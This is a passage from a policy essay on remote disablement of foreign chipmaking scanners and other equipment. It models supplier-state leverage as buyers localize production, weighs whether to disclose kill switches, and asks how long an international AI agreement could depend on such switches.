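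Denmark nevertheless announced in October that it would buy 16 more F-35s, and Belgium had decided that summer to buy another 11. Both had already trained pilots and built hangars for the F-35, and no European manufacturer offered a stealth fighter. Spain, which had no F-35s, ruled out buying any and favored European aircraft. A chipmaker with a fab full of ASML scanners is in Denmark's position, while a country planning its first advanced fab has more freedom to choose, as Spain did.

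Chinese solar inverters are the only case in the table where the buyer's equipment seems to have been shut down remotely. Inverters turn the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and manufacturers connect to them for updates and maintenance. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between the Chinese maker Deye and its American partner Sol-Ark. Reuters also reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters.

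Most buyers of Chinese inverters had not replaced the equipment they already had, even after a demonstrated shutdown. An industry group estimated in 2025 that Chinese inverters managed more than 200 gigawatts of European solar power. European manufacturers make good inverters, but these tend to cost more than Chinese ones. A 2024 Lithuanian law barred Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts, but owners could keep the hardware if they cut the connection.

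Oslo's transport authority, Ruter, responded in much the same way after one of the few public tests of such a capability. In 2025 it tested a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong, and a Dutch bus for comparison, inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Yutong could remotely access the systems controlling its bus's battery and power supply, so in theory it could have stopped the bus. The connection ran through a single SIM card that Ruter could remove. Ruter announced stricter requirements for future purchases and kept its buses running.

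American ports had less choice, because the Shanghai company ZPMC made about 80% of their ship-to-shore cranes and no American company made any. Congressional investigators reported in 2024 that some of the cranes had cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. The port authorities' association replied that it knew of no security breach involving a crane. The US government put a 25% tariff on new Chinese cranes and supported a plan to build cranes in the United States. But the tariff exempted many existing orders, and the old cranes stayed in service.

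### When distrust leads to replacement

Buyers seem to replace a product they distrust when they have a usable substitute, a state willing to pay for it, and an event that makes delay hard to defend. Nvidia's Chinese customers had all three by the autumn of 2025, though much of the pressure to switch had come from American sales bans. In satellite navigation, China had the money and the event but no substitute, and it needed more than 20 years to build one. Europe's F-35 buyers had an alarming event in 2025, but replacing the aircraft would have meant writing off what they had spent and accepting a different kind of fighter.

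A sales ban, a war or an insult on television can also lead buyers to replace a supplier, even if remote control is not involved. Proof of a remote shutdown had little effect on the market for inverters. Buyers who can cut the connection usually try that first, because it costs much less than switching suppliers. This is harder with a chipmaking scanner than with a bus, because a fab that blocks ASML's access also loses its servicing.

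China has had the money to replace imported immersion scanners for years, and the sales bans gave it enough reason to do so, but it has lacked a substitute. Fabs are now testing the first domestic machines. If those prove reliable, Chinese officials will have much less to lose by publicly calling ASML's scanners a security risk. An accusation then would resemble the one against Nvidia, and it would be just as hard to tell whether fear of a kill switch or the arrival of a domestic product had prompted it.

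## What replacement does to the supplier states' leverage

A supplier state's leverage over a country depends on which chipmaking tools the country has replaced, how many foreign ones its fabs still run, and whether its engineers can stop the supplier from shutting those down. Replacing a tenth of one critical kind of tool can therefore make a country much harder to coerce than replacing a third of all its foreign tools, which can leave the supplier with almost as much leverage as before.

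### Breaking a near-monopoly

In Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion, a supplier can demand no more than the buyer would lose by doing without its products. This loss rises steeply as the supplier comes close to controlling the whole market. A buyer with even a small second source can switch to it with some loss, whereas a buyer with no alternative may have to stop production.

Their calculation uses constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a standard way to describe how easily buyers can swap one version of a product for another. The elasticity, σ, is higher when swapping is easier. If a supplier that accounts for a share s of the buyer's spending withdraws, the buyer's costs rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1)), provided that σ is above 1. In logarithms, the loss is

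ln(1/(1 − s)) / (σ − 1).

Suppose domestic toolmakers raise their share of a market from 5% to 15%, leaving foreign suppliers with 85%. The numerator falls from ln 20, about 3.0, to ln 6.67, about 1.9. The denominator doesn't change, so the log loss falls by about 37% whatever the elasticity.

| Foreign share | Log loss, compared with a 95% share |
|---|---|
| 99% | 154% |
| 95% | 100% |
| 85% | 63% |
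| 75% | 46% |
| 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 23% |

The size of the loss still depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ). At σ = 6, the value Clayton and colleagues use for goods, losing a supplier with 95% of the market raises costs by 82%, and losing one with 85% raises them by 46%. At σ = 2, costs rise 20-fold with the 95% supplier gone and almost sevenfold with the 85% supplier gone.

The statistic that they use to measure power in practice is more complicated, because it separates domestic products from foreign ones. For a single sector, it is proportional to

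ln[1 − f + f(1 − ω)^((η − 1)/(σ − 1))] / (1 − η),

where f is the share of spending that goes to foreign products, ω is the share of that foreign spending the supplier controls, and η measures how easily buyers can swap foreign products for domestic ones. If the supplier and its allies control every foreign source, ω is 1. For η above 1, the expression then reduces to the simple formula, with f in place of s and η in place of σ, and the 37% is exact. This is close to the position in advanced lithography when the Netherlands, Japan and the United States act together.

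If a tenth of foreign supply is outside the allies' control, the same rise in the domestic share lowers the loss by only about 16%, because the country could already buy elsewhere. This estimate uses the paper's elasticities for goods (σ = 6 and η = 3). Supplier states therefore have a strong interest in keeping every foreign maker of a critical tool in their coalition. By the simple formula, raising a coalition's share from 90% to 99% doubles the log loss it can threaten.

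An earlier version of the paper, from December 2024, applies this to finance. Clayton and colleagues consider an alternative financial system that grows from 1% to 50% of the market, and conclude that most of the resulting loss of American power would come by the time the system's share reached 10%. They also estimate that the American-led coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved between 2014 and 2021, as Russia prepared for further sanctions.

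According to Yole, Chinese toolmakers' share of their domestic market rose from 8% in 2021 to 23% in 2025. Under the simple formula, this implies a 42% fall in the log loss from a cut-off, which would be a large loss of leverage in four years. But the calculation wrongly treats all chipmaking tools as substitutes for one another.

### The last foreign tool

A domestic etcher can replace a foreign etcher, but not the lithography machine that prints the circuit pattern. Clayton and colleagues note that when the elasticity of substitution between inputs falls to 1, losing a single input stops production, however small its share of spending. The elasticity between the steps in a fab is probably closer to zero, so the step with the least remaining capacity limits what the fab can make.

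The table shows what percentage of a country's capacity at each step comes from domestic tools. The numbers are illustrative, and the average weights each step equally.

| Case | Cleaning | Etching | Deposition | Inspection | Lithography | Average | Output left without foreign tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| All cleaning, etching and deposition domestic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 66 | 5 |
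| More domestic lithography | 60 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 37 | 15 |

Making the three easier steps fully domestic almost doubles the average domestic share but does not increase the output that would survive a complete cut-off. Raising the domestic share of lithography by ten points would triple that output, with little change in the average. An overall localization rate of 35% therefore gives a country little independence if its scanners are still foreign. A supplier state that tracks only the overall rate may get little warning before its leverage falls.

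A country that has replaced the easier tools, such as American etchers and deposition tools, can ignore an American threat to withdraw them. Washington would then depend more on Dutch cooperation and on its control over American parts in ASML's scanners. Replacement can therefore shift leverage from one supplier state to another before it reduces their combined leverage.

Fabs can also substitute one process step for another to some extent. Better domestic etchers make multi-patterning with older scanners easier, which reduces the need for EUV, though fabs still need a scanner. The leverage EUV gives therefore depends on which chips a supplier state wants to stop others from making. If a country can make dangerous numbers of AI chips with DUV machines, the supplier state's leverage comes mainly from immersion scanners.

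A country that builds its own scanners may still be unable to replace some parts or materials. If the scanners need imported lenses or lasers, the makers of those parts would keep their leverage, and the number of specialized components that Gilli and colleagues describe in an EUV machine suggests that they could keep it for a long time. But a lens has no kill switch, so its maker could refuse to sell more lenses while the scanners already built kept working until something broke. Replacing the complete machine would therefore end the threat of a sudden shutdown, even if the country still depended on foreign parts.

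### The delay from machines already installed

Localization rates usually measure the domestic share of new purchases, but remote disablement affects the tools already in use. If a country keeps 100 scanners running, each lasting 20 years and with their ages evenly spread, its fabs replace five a year. If half of the replacements are domestic, the country gains 2.5 domestic scanners a year, and after five years these make up only 12.5% of its fleet.

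Because of this delay, remote disablement gives supplier states leverage for longer than a sales ban does. In the fifth year, a ban would block only half of the country's purchases, but a shutdown would stop 87.5% of its scanners. The 87.5% is based on an assumed scanner life of 20 years. If scanners lasted only ten years, 25% of the fleet would be domestic by then, and a shutdown would stop the other 75%.

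Growth changes the result because the fabs buy machines to expand as well as to replace old ones. If the fleet doubles to 200 in five years, 75 of the original scanners are still in use and the fabs have bought 125 more, half of them domestic.

| Fleet | Years | Scanners in use | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 100 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 12.5% |
| Constant | 10 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25% |
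| Doubles every five years | 5 | 200 | 137.5 | 62.5 | 31% |
| Doubles every five years | 10 | 400 | 225 | 175 | 44% |

Fast growth raises both the domestic share and the number of foreign scanners that a supplier could stop. A supplier that wants to threaten a large economic loss may have more leverage over a growing industry, even as the foreign share falls. A supplier that wants to prevent a country from making AI chips has less leverage, because after five years of growth a shutdown would leave the country with five times as many domestic scanners as it would if the fleet had stayed the same size.

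### Telling an adversary about a switch

A secret kill switch cannot deter anyone, but once the other side learns of it, they can try to defeat it. Green and Long study this problem for secret military capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal* (2020). A new tank still works after an enemy learns of it, but a capability that depends on a weakness in the enemy's own systems may become useless once the enemy finds and fixes that weakness.

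Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that an adversary is likely to disbelieve a government that announces a secret capability without proving it, but proving it may show the adversary what to fix. They advise governments to consider how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it. In a podcast from International Security (2021), Long explains that a state can comfortably reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same thing and the adversary would need a long time to respond. He says it should hide a unique capability that the adversary could defeat by changing a few lines of code.

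American tracking of Soviet missile submarines shows both situations. In the 1960s the United States kept this capability secret because it was unique and Washington believed it was easy to counter. Then the spy John Walker and his associates revealed it to the Soviet Union, which developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where its own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the capability and discussed it publicly, because it believed Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines. The first Soviet response is a warning about scanners because it shows that a state can escape a threat by changing how it operates, without matching the other side's technology.

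The ASML switch would pose a different problem in each of its two proposed uses. If China invaded Taiwan, the switch would stop machines that belong to TSMC. China cannot examine or disconnect those machines before it invades, so the supplier loses little by disclosing the switch. The supplier could also stop EUV scanners by withholding service, since they fail quickly without it. By Green and Long's two tests, the switch is a good capability to reveal in this case.

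A state that broke out of an AI agreement would already have had the scanners for years. Its engineers could have used that time to study the machine's connections, practice running it on its own and look for the shut-off. The switch might also be the only measure that works fast enough on DUV scanners. Green and Long would expect a government to keep quiet about a switch under these conditions, but a secret switch could not deter treaty members from a breakout.

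Revealing what a kill switch does while hiding how it works may ease the conflict for a time. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed it misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Green and Long think this partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

Public knowledge about ASML follows the same pattern. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* relayed a claim by Bloomberg's sources that both companies have ways to disable the machines, but nobody has publicly explained the method. A government thinking of seizing the fabs therefore learned that the machines might be disabled, but not how to prevent it. Whether anyone planned this is unknown.

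Secrecy also makes the switch more likely to fail. In *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long, US Naval War College professor Holmes (2020) warns that a weapon may perform badly, or not work at all, if its users never practice with it in realistic conditions. A switch that has to stop several hundred scanners of different ages and software versions would need rehearsals. Each rehearsal in a customer's fab would make the threat more believable, but it would also let the customer's engineers record what happened.

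### Why a supplier might limit its own power

A supplier can sometimes keep more leverage by limiting its threats. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, countries ban the hegemon's product if they expect the hegemon to take the whole benefit of it, which leaves the hegemon with nothing to withdraw. The economists then let the hegemon commit in advance to taking only a fixed fraction of foreign firms' profits. If that fraction is small enough, countries keep using the product, and both they and the hegemon are better off than without the commitment.

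Suppose a country's fabs earn 10 a year with foreign tools and 6 without them. A supplier with no limits would demand 4, leaving the country no better off than without the foreign tools. The country would then build its own, and the supplier would get nothing. If the supplier can credibly promise to take no more than a tenth of the fabs' earnings, it gets 1 a year and the country keeps 9.

Such a promise reduces a country's precautions but doesn't end them. Countries in the model still tax the hegemon's product, by 25% if the product's network effect (how strongly its productivity rises with use around the world) is 0.25. The hegemon uses some of its remaining influence to offset the tax. In the more general model, the best limit depends on how much the hegemon loses by demanding less and how much it gains as other countries relax their defenses.

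The result in the basic model holds if the hegemon's product is sufficiently better value than the domestic alternative. ASML's scanners probably meet that condition today, but their advantage will shrink as Chinese machines improve. A promise of restraint would therefore do more to slow replacement if made while domestic scanners were still poor. An early promise would also be easier to believe, because a supplier has less to lose by breaking its word once its leverage is fading.

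Competition between the United States and China, however, gives supplier states a reason to tighten restrictions. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two hegemons that trade with each other while competing for influence over other countries. When their products are close substitutes, each has a stronger motive to restrict sales to its rival and to press other countries not to buy the rival's goods, since those goods give them an alternative. If Chinese scanners became good enough to export, ASML's home government and its allies would lose leverage over third countries as well as over China. They would then have more reason to cut off parts supplies to Chinese toolmakers, just when restraint might have kept Chinese fabs buying from ASML.

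### What would make a narrow trigger believable

An AI agreement could allow remote disablement only after a defined breach, such as making prohibited chips or expelling inspectors from a fab. No wording of this condition would reassure a country that wanted to keep the option of breaking out of the agreement.

Under an agreement that included a kill switch, buyers would mainly worry that a supplier state could disable their scanners even if the agreed trigger had not occurred. The Dutch government could order ASML to do it, and Washington could press the Dutch. Buyers would want the scanner itself to require approval from several governments, including some they trusted. Ansari rates such shared cryptographic control as speculative even for AI chips, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, cannot disable nuclear plants remotely. States would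 therefore have to accept more outside control than they have accepted for nuclear energy.

Shared approval would not be enough if ASML could bypass it. The reported shut-off works through servicing and updates, so ASML might be able to send a different command through the same channel or add another switch later. Someone would have to check each update. The buyer's engineers might learn how to defeat the switch if they did this, but inspectors from countries that neither make the tools nor own the fabs could check the software and tell the buyer only whether it met the agreed rules.

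A promise about the kill switch would give buyers little reason to stop building their own scanners if Washington could still ban sales or end servicing over an unrelated dispute. Supplier states would also have to guarantee sales, parts and maintenance to countries that complied, which would mean giving up much of the policy Congress is considering in the MATCH Act.

Finally, the supplier would have to lose something it valued if it misused the switch. An agreement might allow every member to disconnect its tools if a supplier used the switch without approval, so the supplier would lose its hold over all of them after one improper shutdown. Clayton and colleagues see international organizations as one way for a powerful state to bind itself. They also suggest that the current American and Chinese leaders feel less bound by international rules than earlier ones did, so buyers may doubt any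 promise that rests on law alone.

### How long an AI agreement could rely on disablement

A ten-year agreement that relies on remote disablement and begins in 2027 would run until 2037. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking that makes hardware controls possible to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are scenarios for AI hardware in general, and they reflect new ways to train AI as well as new fabs. For scanners, a more useful measure is how many domestic machines would keep working after a shutdown.

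The next table starts with 350 foreign immersion scanners, which is @lithos_graphein's estimate for China. It assumes that every foreign machine stops when ordered, that domestic scanners work half as fast, and that no other step limits production. The last column shows how long the domestic scanners would need to make the chips the original fleet could make in six months.

| Domestic scanners built each year | Number after ten years | Equivalent in foreign scanners | Time to match six months of the original fleet's output |
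|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 42 months |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 21 months |
| 40 | 400 | 200 | 10.5 months |

Shanghai Aishengna plans to make 20 scanners a year in 2027. At that rate, a shutdown in the tenth year would no longer prevent a breakout, but it would give other governments 15 more months to respond. Its deterrent effect would depend on what those governments could do in that time. Holding domestic production to ten scanners a year, perhaps by selling good foreign scanners under a believable promise of restraint, would make a breakout take twice as long.

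These figures are probably too favorable to the switch. AI developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given capability, so by 2037 a breakout might require far less than six months of the original fleet's output. The state would also have had ten years to work on its foreign scanners. Ansari argues that even governments cannot practically alter thousands of AI chips one by one, but a few hundred scanners worth tens of millions of dollars each are a much easier target. Members of an agreement could realistically expect, at most, seals and records that reveal tampering, which would at least give them warning before a breakout began.

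A treaty meant to last ten years or more would therefore have to cover domestic scanners from the start, while there are still few to count. Members could declare each machine they built, accept limits on the total, or fit their own tools with the same jointly controlled switch. The treaty would also need inspectors in the fabs. Ansari cites research that satellite images and electricity data can confirm whether a fab has shut down, and that fab inspections need further study but no fundamentally new technology. Inspection works the same way whoever made the tools, so it could take over as the switch became less effective. But inspectors can only report a breach, so once a member could break out of the treaty using domestic scanners, the others would need another way to stop it.
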